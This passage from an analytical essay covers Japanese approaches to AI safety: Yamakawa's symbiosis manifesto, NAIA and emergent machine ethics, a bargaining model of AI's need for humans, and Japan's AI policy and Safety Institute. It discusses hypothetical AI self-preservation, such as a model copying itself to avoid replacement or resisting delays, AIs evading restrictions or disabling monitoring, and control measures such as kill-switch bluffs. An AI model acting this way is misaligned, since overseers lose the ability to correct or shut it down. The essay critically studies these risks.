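- **Guidance** would try to encourage altruism in superintelligence and manage its early growth. A brain-like AGI might serve as an interpreter between it and people, which gives Yamakawa's old research programme a smaller job.
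- **Human enhancement** is mostly about society. It covers finding a purpose in life without work, passing on culture, decentralising institutions and perhaps settling in space.

Parts of the guidance branch conflict with the goal of symbiosis. Yamakawa suggested that humanity might develop ways to attack a superintelligence, such as switches that set off electromagnetic pulses, or might bluff that it has kill switches. He warned that this could destroy trust. Publishing a plan to bluff a much more intelligent system also seems unwise. His ten draft principles for human survival show how much he was prepared to concede, since four refer to life under AI control.

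### How long AI would need people

An AI that relies on people to run power stations and replace broken chips has a reason to keep them alive. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) tried to estimate how long that reliance would last. With ChatGPT's help, he listed 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself in the physical world, including self-repair, energy supply and self-replication. He then asked chatbots to rate the difficulty of each, from 1 (solvable within a few years) to 5 (possibly more than a century away). They gave separate ratings for AIs with people on hand, with remote human help, alone on Earth and alone in space.

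In four of the five runs, the task broadly became harder with less help. The estimates were several decades with people on hand and, for many of the technologies, just under a century with remote help. Yamakawa concluded that an AI with no help would probably need more than 100 years. The fifth run, the second with Google's Gemini, produced the reverse order, with AIs alone in space able to achieve most of the technologies within a few decades. Yamakawa thought this result might reflect a real insight, since space has plentiful sunlight, few regulations and no people competing for resources. But the first Gemini run had given the opposite answer in a similar set-up, so confusion over the scale seems at least as likely.

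He cautioned against trusting these predictions too much, and there are other reasons to doubt the figure of a century. One of the models had a knowledge cutoff of September 2021. The ratings also did not account for how quickly AI might automate software research, as he pointed out. Most importantly, the figure is for an AI that gets no human help. Many companies want robots and automated factories, so the estimate of several decades with full human support is more relevant.

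Yamakawa suggested that people could bargain with their physical abilities during this period, and could prolong it by delaying the technologies that make AI independent. An AI that wanted to survive might resist the delay or force people to work for it. Even a peaceful bargain would protect only the people the AI needs, so it could treat a few hundred thousand technicians very well and disregard everyone else.

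### Could a society of AIs avoid destroying itself?

Yamakawa (2024), in *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, argued that a society of AIs could keep the peace more easily than biological life can. This matters if people come to depend on such a society and it is too complex for them to manage. Living things multiply exponentially in a finite world and produce offspring like themselves. They favour their own kind, mistrust others and fight over resources, and a group that uses resources sparingly loses to a greedier rival. Once they have technology that can destroy everything, a fight between them can end all life.

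Digital life forms, by which Yamakawa meant AIs that sustain themselves, would not have to live this way. Their designers could build an individual for a particular task, pause it when the task is done and restart it later, so it would have less reason to try to keep running continuously. They could share designs and communicate more reliably than animals. Each individual would break a common goal into smaller goals, share these with the others and check that no individual's goals conflict with the common one. If all of them trusted this system, none would need to prepare for an attack.

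This shows that a digital society could restrain itself, but not that it would. Software can multiply far faster than rabbits, and Yamakawa's point about greedy rivals also applies to any group of AIs that escapes the system. Reliable communication does not guarantee honesty, because it transmits lies as accurately as truths. He claims only that a "properly designed" society could last, and most of the difficulty is in designing it properly. Peace among AIs would not necessarily help humans either, because a society that activates only the individuals it needs has no obvious reason to spend resources on eight billion people.

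### The Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis

In February 2025, Yamakawa's *Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision* introduced the "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis", that some advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. He treated an AI's willingness to preserve humanity as a combination of self-interest and ethics. He expected the self-interest to weaken as the AI stopped needing people, which would be dangerous if its ethics had not yet developed. He therefore prioritized speeding up the convergence and surviving until it happens.

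NAIA, the Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement, would be in charge of this transition. AIs would have to trust it more than any other human organisation, and selected AIs would advise it. It would widen or narrow each AI's permissions according to regular audits, and measure the risk of "betrayal", by which Yamakawa meant a rational response to restrictions, not resentment. He argued that overly tight controls give an AI a reason to evade them and overly loose ones let rogue AIs multiply. He wanted a few fixed prohibitions, for example on large-scale harm, and more freedom otherwise. NAIA was only a concept, and he did not say how to find the right balance.

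The hypothesis is too vague to test as it stands. Its conditions are the environment, the initial design and the algorithms, which cover nearly everything that could affect an AI's values. Because the claim is only that "some" AI "may" converge, one benevolent AI would confirm it, but no number of hostile ones would refute it. Yamakawa called the hypothesis unproven and said researchers still had to work out the conditions.

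A more useful version would specify a kind of training environment and predict that agents trained in it, with varied starting goals, will learn to protect others who can neither help nor harm them. It would gain support if the agents kept doing this as they became more capable and the gap in power grew, and lose support if they stopped once the weaker agents became useless or whenever they believed nobody was watching. Cooperation between equals would be poor evidence, because equals can reward and punish each other.

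The hypothesis seems better read as a premise than as a prediction. Yamakawa (2025), in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, justified it by saying that human efforts would be futile if benevolent convergence were impossible. This can be a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it is not evidence that such convergence is possible.

Humanity also has options under the alternative. Yamakawa's 2024 proposal allowed that people might halt development or discover a means of control, and neither requires AI to become benevolent by itself. Better cyber defences help whether or not AIs converge on good values, but people who loosen their control because they expect convergence will be worse off if it never comes.

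### The manifesto and its reception

Yamakawa published the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto under his own name on 13 June 2025, at the Interop Tokyo technology show. Its single sentence states his belief that symbiosis among diverse intelligences is humanity's most promising route to a lasting future. In his announcement, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), he called for "equal coexistence with AI" and criticised reliance on one-sided control. He proposed building good relations with frontier AIs, encouraging them to develop ethical principles, and suppressing human conflicts that could harm them.

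In his lecture that July, Yamakawa added that leadership should pass from humans first to humans and AIs together, and finally to AIs. This plan goes beyond living in peace with AIs, which doesn't require them to govern, and is very different from the government's human-centred policy.

The nine early signatories included the mathematical neuroscientist Shunichi Amari, the American AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, the roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi and the philosopher Shigeru Taguchi, as well as a manga artist and a science fiction writer. None listed a job at a frontier AI company. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, employees of AI developers find it hard to sign even if they agree, because their employers present AI as a tool.

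Another signatory, Hitoshi Matsubara, has long worked on AI that plays shogi, or Japanese chess. He said he agreed almost by reflex, having grown up with the robot hero Astro Boy, and he argued that a tool can also be a partner. Shogi programs now outplay every human, but professionals train with them, and the young champion Sota Fujii has brought the game more attention than ever. This shows that people can flourish at something machines do better, but Yamakawa fears AIs with aims in the wider world, which shogi programs don't have. Matsubara also suggested that people may already live in symbiosis with their smartphones. That use of the word is so broad that even Matsuo, who considered AI a "subsystem" of human society, could sign without changing his views.

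Yamakawa acknowledged in *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* that people were hesitating to sign the manifesto, and he started a series of public discussions to win them over. Speakers at the first one blamed the hesitation on Western Christian ideas of human supremacy, instinctive fear, the position of company employees, and the belief that AI may overtake humans too fast for symbiosis to be realistic. Only the last is an argument against the manifesto, since the others explain why people might disagree without showing that those people are wrong.

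Press coverage was friendlier. A commentary in The Japan Times on 19 June 2025 contrasted the "Terminator" view of AI with the idea of machines as valued colleagues, and presented the proposal as a way to reach the more benign future. Yamakawa's author page on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, showed 7 points and two comments for the announcement, and −2 points and no comments for the NAIA proposal. These scores measure attention and popularity more than merit, but they suggest he had not yet reached the audience most likely to criticise him in detail.

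The announcement described the initiative as "globally distinctive" and linked it to a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots as companions. But *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) had appeared two months earlier. It included principles that both humans and superintelligence would follow, and warned that nothing guarantees harmony. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suggested in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, a September 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute, that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that people must learn to live with. Japanese culture may have made symbiosis easier to accept, but others have reached similar ideas.

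### Does symbiosis require solved alignment?

The main objection appeared in the comments on the announcement. One reader wrote that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving the alignment or control problem, because otherwise the superintelligence would eventually do something catastrophic. Another reader replied that the manifesto implies more spending on alignment and control, and also explores how people might flourish if control fails. This reader thought the coexistence need not be equal, and that a superintelligence might turn out to be partly aligned.

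The reply is more moderate than the text it defends, which did use the word "equal". Planning for failure is compatible with trying to succeed, as the reply argues, and such planning could help most if AI is partly aligned. A superintelligence that cares about people a little might treat them differently depending on their conduct and institutions, but friendly relations are unlikely to save them from one that neither cares about them nor needs them.

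The objection seems largely correct. For symbiosis to last, a superintelligence must give some weight to human well-being. If people deliberately bring this about, they have solved at least part of the alignment problem, whether by training the AI directly or by arranging for its ethics to develop. Yamakawa proposes a different target within alignment, benevolence instead of obedience, and a different method of reaching it.

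### Emergent machine ethics

That method is emergent machine ethics, which Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues define in *Emergent Machine Ethics* (2025) as the study of how ethics arises from interactions among AIs, humans and hybrids of the two. Researchers would let many learning agents interact, study which norms develop, and adjust conditions such as computing power and communication to favour cooperation. They would look for norms that are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few agents that break them cannot gain an advantage and spread. Traditionally, engineers instead choose ethical rules and check that a machine follows them.

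AIs and humans would also evaluate each other's conduct, and AIs would learn to refuse destructive work such as writing malware. Developers would still give the AI its starting values through ordinary alignment methods, including imitation and training on written principles. They would explain their reasons to the AI and then let its ethics develop, instead of trying to make its values permanent.

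Yamakawa and colleagues argue that control will fail because human supervision cannot keep up with superintelligence, fixed values go out of date, and groups of AIs behave in ways that are hard to control. Their points about supervision and groups also count against their own plan. If people cannot judge what a superintelligence does, they cannot tell whether the ethics it has developed is good. If they cannot steer groups of AIs, they will also struggle to steer the norms those groups produce, which can be stable among AIs but exclude humans. Yamakawa and colleagues describe convergence on good ethics as a hope rather than an inevitability, and they list large-scale experiments as future work.

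The proposal also keeps a good deal of control over AI. An "AI immune system" would detect dangerous AIs and isolate them or shut them down. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes a discussion in which the entrepreneur Kazuya Saginawa asked who would decide what counts as deviant. Yamakawa answered that evidence should settle disputes about facts, while disputes about values need higher-level rules that let different values coexist. This is reasonable for slow disputes, but the panel also wanted some shutdowns to happen within ten seconds. Hayashi proposed "cognitive warfare against AI", which would steer the beliefs of groups of AIs as an election campaign steers voters. Like the bluff about kill switches, this fits poorly with a plan that needs the AIs' trust.

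ALIGN's Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter began on 1 January 2026, with Yamakawa as chair and a council that includes neuroscientists, a legal philosopher and several entrepreneurs, though it had yet to write its mission. Later that month, he and seven others held a workshop in Singapore at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues report in *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop* that reviewers accepted 11 of 23 submissions. The workshop covered both emergent ethics and formal methods, in which researchers specify a system's behaviour mathematically and verify it. The organisers' *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* describes the two approaches as complementary. This is more cautious than the December paper, which listed formal methods under a control paradigm and predicted that the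 paradigm would become infeasible.

### Forms of government with superintelligence

Misaki Inoue's workshop paper *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, published in February 2026, sorted three futures by Aristotle's classification of governments. Aristotle classified governments by how many rule and whether they rule for the common good or for themselves. In a singleton scenario, one AI or its owner has overwhelming power. In a multipolar scenario, several states or companies compete with powerful AIs. In an ecosystem scenario, which Inoue traces to Yamakawa's 2017 interview, many AIs, people and organisations depend on one another.

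| Scenario | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Monarchy: alignment succeeds and the ruler considers human welfare | Tyranny: alignment fails and the AI pursues its own objective |
| Multipolar | Aristocracy: rivals cooperate under something like a stronger nuclear treaty | Oligarchy: destructive competition |
| Ecosystem | Polity: mutual dependence balances everyone's interests | Mob rule: short-sighted agents exhaust resources or errors spread |

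Inoue considers the ecosystem the most desirable and promising of the three, because AIs that depend on a stable network have a reason to maintain it. But the scenario assumes mutual dependence from the start, while Yamakawa expects AI's dependence on humans to end. The AIs might still need one another and balance their interests while excluding humans, as Aristotle's polity, a government of citizens, excluded slaves.

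### What could humans offer?

When someone at the July 2025 discussion asked what humans can offer AIs, Yamakawa said that AIs could learn from the robustness and redundancy biological societies have developed over a long time. This is probably true for a while, but an AI could study records of those societies without keeping them going. A stronger version of his answer is that people could serve as a backup, because a software flaw that disabled every AI would not disable them, and they might be able to restart the machines. However, a backup might need only a small population, and those people would not have to be happy to fill that role.

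A simple model shows why bargaining eventually fails. Suppose that an AI spends c in each period on supporting people, and they give it something worth b in return. If it stops, it saves c but receives b only once more. Let w be the probability that the relationship continues for another period. Support is then worth (b − c)/(1 − w) in total and stopping is worth b, so a selfish AI does better by continuing only if

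w × b > c

If b is 10 and c is 2, support is worthwhile whenever w is above 0.2. But if robots take over human work and b falls to 1, support is never worthwhile, however long the relationship lasts.

An AI that valued human well-being for its own sake, at v per period, would go on supporting people who gave it nothing as long as v was greater than c. This is the most hopeful version of Yamakawa's case, because c might be tiny for a superintelligence with the resources of the solar system, so a little benevolence might be enough. Early on, c would be higher because the AI would still have to compete with people for land and energy on Earth. Yamakawa's NAIA proposal lists the motivation of an AI that no longer needs people as an open problem, with emergent machine ethics as his main candidate for solving it.

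## Matsuo, government AI strategy and Society 5.0, 2023–2026

While Yamakawa was preparing for AI that people might not be able to control, Matsuo was advising the Japanese government, which mostly wanted the country to use and build more AI.

### Matsuo's official posts

In 2023 the government created an AI Strategy Council with Matsuo as chair. Its eight members came from universities, a law firm and companies, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida attended the first meeting. The council advised ministers, who made the decisions. According to a government chart, its conclusions were to inform national economic and innovation strategies and work on international rules.

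From 2024 Matsuo also chaired a study group on AI regulation, according to his slides of March 2025. The government was preparing its AI bill at the time. He then became chair of a larger body, the expert panel on AI strategy, whose roster lists 16 members. The panel gives opinions on the government's AI Basic Plan, but the prime minister's AI Strategy Headquarters settles the draft and the cabinet adopts it. On 4 November 2025 Matsuo proposed six working groups and the panel's members agreed, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes.

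Cabinet Office minutes show that he was still chairing the panel on 9 April 2026. An article on the panel's October meeting, 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026), lists him in a six-person working group that will choose indicators of the plan's progress, but does not name the panel's chair. So he has had regular access to ministers for more than three years, but no power to make or block rules.

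Matsuo has also been an outside director of SoftBank Group, a large investor in AI, since 2019, according to his Nobel Prize (2025) speaker biography. This is a possible conflict of interest when he advises on regulation. Other panel members have similar ties, including executives from Sony, NEC and the AI company Sakana AI.

### What Matsuo has said since 2023

Matsuo discussed risk and regulation at a round table on 4 April 2024, which the magazine Japan Spotlight published as *AIは、人間の敵か味方か？* (2024) ("Is AI Humanity's Enemy or Ally?"). The moderator asked what the singularity would mean for humanity and for Japan. Matsuo replied that starting there would make the discussion wander and that making good use of existing generative AI was more important, though he expected several more big breakthroughs.

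He said that developers needed to address the dangers by being clearer about their training data and building guardrails against dangerous or discriminatory output. He called these technical problems that needed research. They all concern what a model produces when someone uses it, rather than a system that resists correction. Akiko Murakami, director of the government's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), said in the same discussion that the technology would eventually carry singularity risks, although she thought the benefits to companies were greater for now.

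Matsuo praised Japan's approach to regulation. He thought the European Union had chosen strict rules and the United States had chosen innovation, while Japan and Britain balanced the two. His main complaint was that companies were too timid. If a firm trains a model on a cloud server in Singapore, a lawyer may say that Singapore's copyright law could apply, and the employee in charge then hesitates even though the risk is almost nil. Matsuo wanted the government to set precedents so that individual employees would not have to take responsibility. This is a sensible remedy for trivial legal risks but would be a bad one for serious risks, where somebody needs to be responsible for saying no.

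Matsuo said Japan was "completely behind" in digital technology, though it was putting up a good fight in generative AI. He compared its position to a losing game of shogi, in which the player has no clear path to victory and the best strategy is to keep playing the best moves and wait for a chance. In November 2025 he told the panel that Japan had played the best moves so far but now needed a strategy with a clearer direction. In April 2026 he named three things to work out: relations with the United States, middle powers and the Global South; what each group in Japan should do; and how laws, guidelines, certificates and subsidies should fit together. He believed this would produce a strategy that could win globally.

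Matsuo did not discuss AGI, human extinction or loss of control in the 2024 round table or in his recorded remarks of November 2025 and April 2026. He came closest in November 2025, when he called AI a central pillar of economic growth and said it also needed "very careful and responsible" handling, but did not say why it needed such care.

Other members of Matsuo's panel went further than he did. In November 2025 Murakami wanted the plan written with future AGI in mind. In April 2026 Yuko Harayama, who heads an international AI support centre in Tokyo, warned that people may become unable to act when systems exceed the limits of human cognition. Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, said that AI was approaching a point of no return and suggested that the law might one day require that AI, rather than people, ensure safety. Matsuo spoke after them about strategy.

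This is reasonable evidence of his priorities as chair but weak evidence of his beliefs, because the minutes are summaries and a chair's job is to pull a discussion together. He has also written about the subject elsewhere, in a review of Ray Kurzweil's latest book on the singularity that Matsuo Lab's *Prof. Matsuo's comments were published in Asahi Shimbun Digital* lists under January 2025. His official remarks do not show whether he still believes, as he did in 2015, that a machine without life has no goals of its own.

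### The AI Promotion Act and the basic plans

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Koskinen notes that the act has no penalties. A draft outline of the bill from December 2024 makes its main purpose clear. The first principle in the outline was to keep Japan able to develop AI and to make its AI industry more competitive, while transparency and proper conduct came third.

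Article 16 of the act lets the government gather information, investigate problems and give guidance. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor on Matsuo's panel, pointed out in April 2026 that the information-gathering is voluntary and asked how to make it effective as AI becomes part of society's infrastructure. Cooperative companies will probably answer anyway, but the act sets no fine for refusing, so the weakness would matter most with a developer that had something to hide.

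The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The plan required J-AISI to double its staff immediately and to evaluate AI models. Within four months, the panel was discussing a revision.

On 10 July 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government settled a draft of the second plan, built around a society-wide "AI transformation" (AX). In her remarks, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), she promised heavy public and private investment in "vertical AI" (systems for particular industries) and "physical AI", which operates robots and other machines. The Cabinet Office's slides *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026) attribute the urgency to a shrinking workforce. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population has fallen by 15 million people, or about a fifth, in 30 years. The slides cite an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save the labour of 12 million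 workers.

Takaichi named cyberattacks as a new risk of high-performance AI. She promised to strengthen J-AISI and to review the AI Promotion Act so that the government could assess such systems. This would be a substantial change to a law that relies on voluntary cooperation. But an assessment only makes people safer if someone can act on a bad result, and she did not say whether the government could delay or block a model that failed.

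The government then treated other parts of the programme as more pressing than the review. On 22 October 2026 Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara opened a new council on AI and digital reform. *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, reports that he set three priorities for the end of the year: a concrete picture of AX, principles for regulatory reform and a plan to speed up adoption. He left "strengthening AI governance" until after the new year, but told the AI minister to keep working on the act and on J-AISI, so the work was delayed by some months rather than cancelled.

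The expert panel met four days later. According to 日本時事新聞, a seven-person working group would study whether the law needs to change to address cases where misuse or "unexpected behaviour" of high-performance AI seriously endangers people's lives. This was the closest item to loss of control that the government had put on its agenda by then. "Unexpected behaviour" could cover an AI agent that disables its own monitoring, but it could equally mean a medical system that recommends the wrong dose. The results are due to inform a third basic plan around June 2027.

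The government's ambitions kept growing. On 25 November 2026 Jiji Press reported, in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), that Japan will declare its aim to become the leading AI nation after the United States and China. Its revised national security documents will include this goal, along with plans to rely less on foreign AI and to acquire technology that other countries cannot do without. These plans could give Japan more say over how others develop AI, and they give the government another reason to avoid rules that might slow Japanese companies down.

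### The AI Safety Institute

Any government assessment of frontier AI would depend heavily on J-AISI, which has plenty of money but few staff. Koskinen reports that its funding rose from ¥380 million in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget to ¥8.8 billion in the fiscal 2025 one. In April 2026 it had 31 staff, including people who also held other posts. The fiscal 2025 money comes to about $1.8 million per person, though it may also have to pay for computing and outside contracts. J-AISI's near-term target is 60 staff, and the prime minister has told it to aim for about 200, the size of its British counterpart.

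The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) has difficulty hiring. Its annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), attributes this to a shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil servants' pay. The report also describes J-AISI as a "virtual organization" that has to work under several bodies' information rules, which makes it slow to respond.

J-AISI has still produced a good deal. It has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It released a free evaluation tool in September 2025, and later added advice on handling AI incidents and a handbook for companies' chief AI officers. It has joined other countries' institutes in testing models, including a joint test on evaluating them in different languages, and it signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025. This work should help companies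 that want to use chatbots without leaking customer data.

According to Koskinen, J-AISI had not published an evaluation of any frontier model by August 2026. Its own March 2026 report is consistent with this, listing frontier evaluation as a future task. J-AISI planned to start building an environment where outsiders could test AI, and later to use it to study the misuse of frontier systems. The plan does not mention testing whether a model would deceive its operators or resist being switched off. Unless J-AISI has done work that it has not made public, ministers who want to know whether a new model is dangerous will have to rely on its developer or a foreign institute.

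Murakami sees safety as only one of the institute's purposes. She told Matsuo's panel in November 2025 that the real aim was to increase Japan's national strength through innovation, and that J-AISI should work with bodies that promote innovation.

### Does "human-centred" cover loss of control?

The council that introduced Society 5.0 in 2015 did not address whether people could keep control of very capable machines. The government could have taken up the question in 2018, when it convened experts to write principles for a "human-centred AI society". The minutes of their meeting on 2 October 2018 show that they included Ryota Kanai, who later co-founded ALIGN.

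The phrase survives in J-AISI's definition of AI safety, which begins with a "human-centric approach" and adds safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Several of these could apply to frontier AI:

- Safety means reducing physical, psychological and economic risks to society, which in principle includes a catastrophe.
- Security covers weaknesses in AI systems and attacks from outside, so it would apply to the theft of a powerful model.
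- Transparency includes making a system verifiable, which could justify outside tests of how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

Suppose a developer discovers during testing that its new model has copied itself to an outside server to avoid being replaced. Transparency might require the developer to tell someone, and security might require it to fix the vulnerability. But the definition doesn't require the developer to keep the ability to shut the model down, or to stop training if it can't. The definition also refers to risks "arising from the use of AI", which fits a biased hiring program better than a system that nobody is using any more.

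The 2015 definition of the super smart society requires services that meet everyone's needs. An AI that made all the important decisions could provide those services for years, and people might notice that they had lost control only when they wanted something the AI would not give them. "Human-centred" can naturally be read as implying human control, since a society that machines run is hardly centred on humans, and the government could adopt that reading by saying so.

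A communications ministry study group looking ahead to 2050 met on 27 October 2026 to discuss what "human-centred" will mean once AI helps to form people's judgements. 日本時事新聞 reports in *AIと脳情報技術で問われる「人間中心」* (2026) that the group's secretariat thought the modern idea of humans as autonomous decision-makers might come into question. At the same meeting Tomoatsu Kokubo, a legal scholar at Keio University, suggested discussing a right to disconnect from AI systems and escape their influence. The group is concerned with people gradually handing over their judgement to AI. This is a different problem from AI escaping human control, but the two could be linked, because people who have stopped thinking for themselves would oversee AI poorly.

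Society 5.0 seems to play no real part in how Matsuo, Yamakawa or ALIGN argue about AI safety. Matsuo does not use the term in the 2024 round table or in his recorded remarks to the panel. Yamakawa argues from instrumental convergence and the limits of human control, and ALIGN's theoretical work starts from models of ideal agents, so neither argument depends on the government's vision. Takahashi's "harmonious society" of humans, AI and AGI comes closest to Society 5.0 but goes well beyond what the government had in mind. The government itself now prefers a newer label, AX, which Takaichi in July and Kihara in October both used without mentioning Society 5.0.

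### Human-centred policy and symbiosis

Under the government's human-centred policy, AI is valuable for what it does for people. Yamakawa's symbiosis differs mainly in that the well-being of AIs also counts.

If an AI system began to behave suspiciously, a human-centred government would switch it off and lose only the service it provided. Yamakawa's plan also allows shutdowns, but someone would have to consider the harm to the AI and whether other AIs would trust people less afterwards. If AIs have no experiences, worrying about harm to them is a mistake that could lead to human deaths. If they do have experiences, a human-centred policy might ignore the suffering of an enormous number of minds. Nobody has a reliable test for whether AIs have experiences, which is a reason to study the question before giving them rights that would be hard to withdraw.

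Human-centred policy is based on the assumption that people will keep control of AI, and it includes no plan for losing that control. Yamakawa's symbiosis approach is such a plan, but it depends on AIs that care about people, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. A government could borrow from Yamakawa without accepting his view of AI well-being, for example by preparing for a failure of control as it prepares for earthquakes.

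The government's robotics programme conflicts directly with Yamakawa's strategy of bargaining with AI, which works only while AI needs people to do physical work. Japan is now investing heavily in machines that can do that work. An ageing country has good reasons to build them, but if the programme succeeded, people would have less time to bargain with AI.

### Kuniyoshi's robots

Yasuo Kuniyoshi, who directs the University of Tokyo's AI Center, wants Japan to have far more robots than it does now. He runs a government research programme that aims to create robots that learn for themselves and live alongside people by 2050. Moriyama (2026), in *AIに「人間性」や「道徳」は宿るか* ("Can 'Humanity' and 'Morality' Dwell in AI?"), reported on a lecture Kuniyoshi gave on 13 November 2026, in which he spoke for himself and not for the programme.

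Kuniyoshi saw little chance of beating the United States and China at building ever larger models, although he thought Japan still needed its own in case it lost access to foreign ones. He proposed that Japan instead develop strengths in embodiment, cognitive development and humanity. An AI's intelligence would grow out of having a body and learning through it, as a child's does. His example was a woodworking shop where a humanoid robot helps a master craftsman, learns his skills and passes them on to newcomers. He imagined more than two such robots for every person, linked in a "robot cloud" that could send them wherever society needed them.

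This is a better route to machines with human-like morality than Yamakawa's brain-like design of 2017, because it adds a body and something like a childhood. A robot that has fallen over or felt a chisel slip may understand injury better than a model that has only read about it.

A robot could understand injury without caring about it. Children become moral partly because they start out weak, depend on others and want affection, and engineers would have to decide whether to give robots anything similar. Even then the result would be uncertain, since plenty of people with bodies and loving parents grow up to be cruel. Mistakes would also be more serious than with a single child, because a company could copy a badly raised robot's software into millions of bodies overnight. Before any such copying, researchers would need to check that a robot's good behaviour in the workshop continued when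 it had more power and no master watching.
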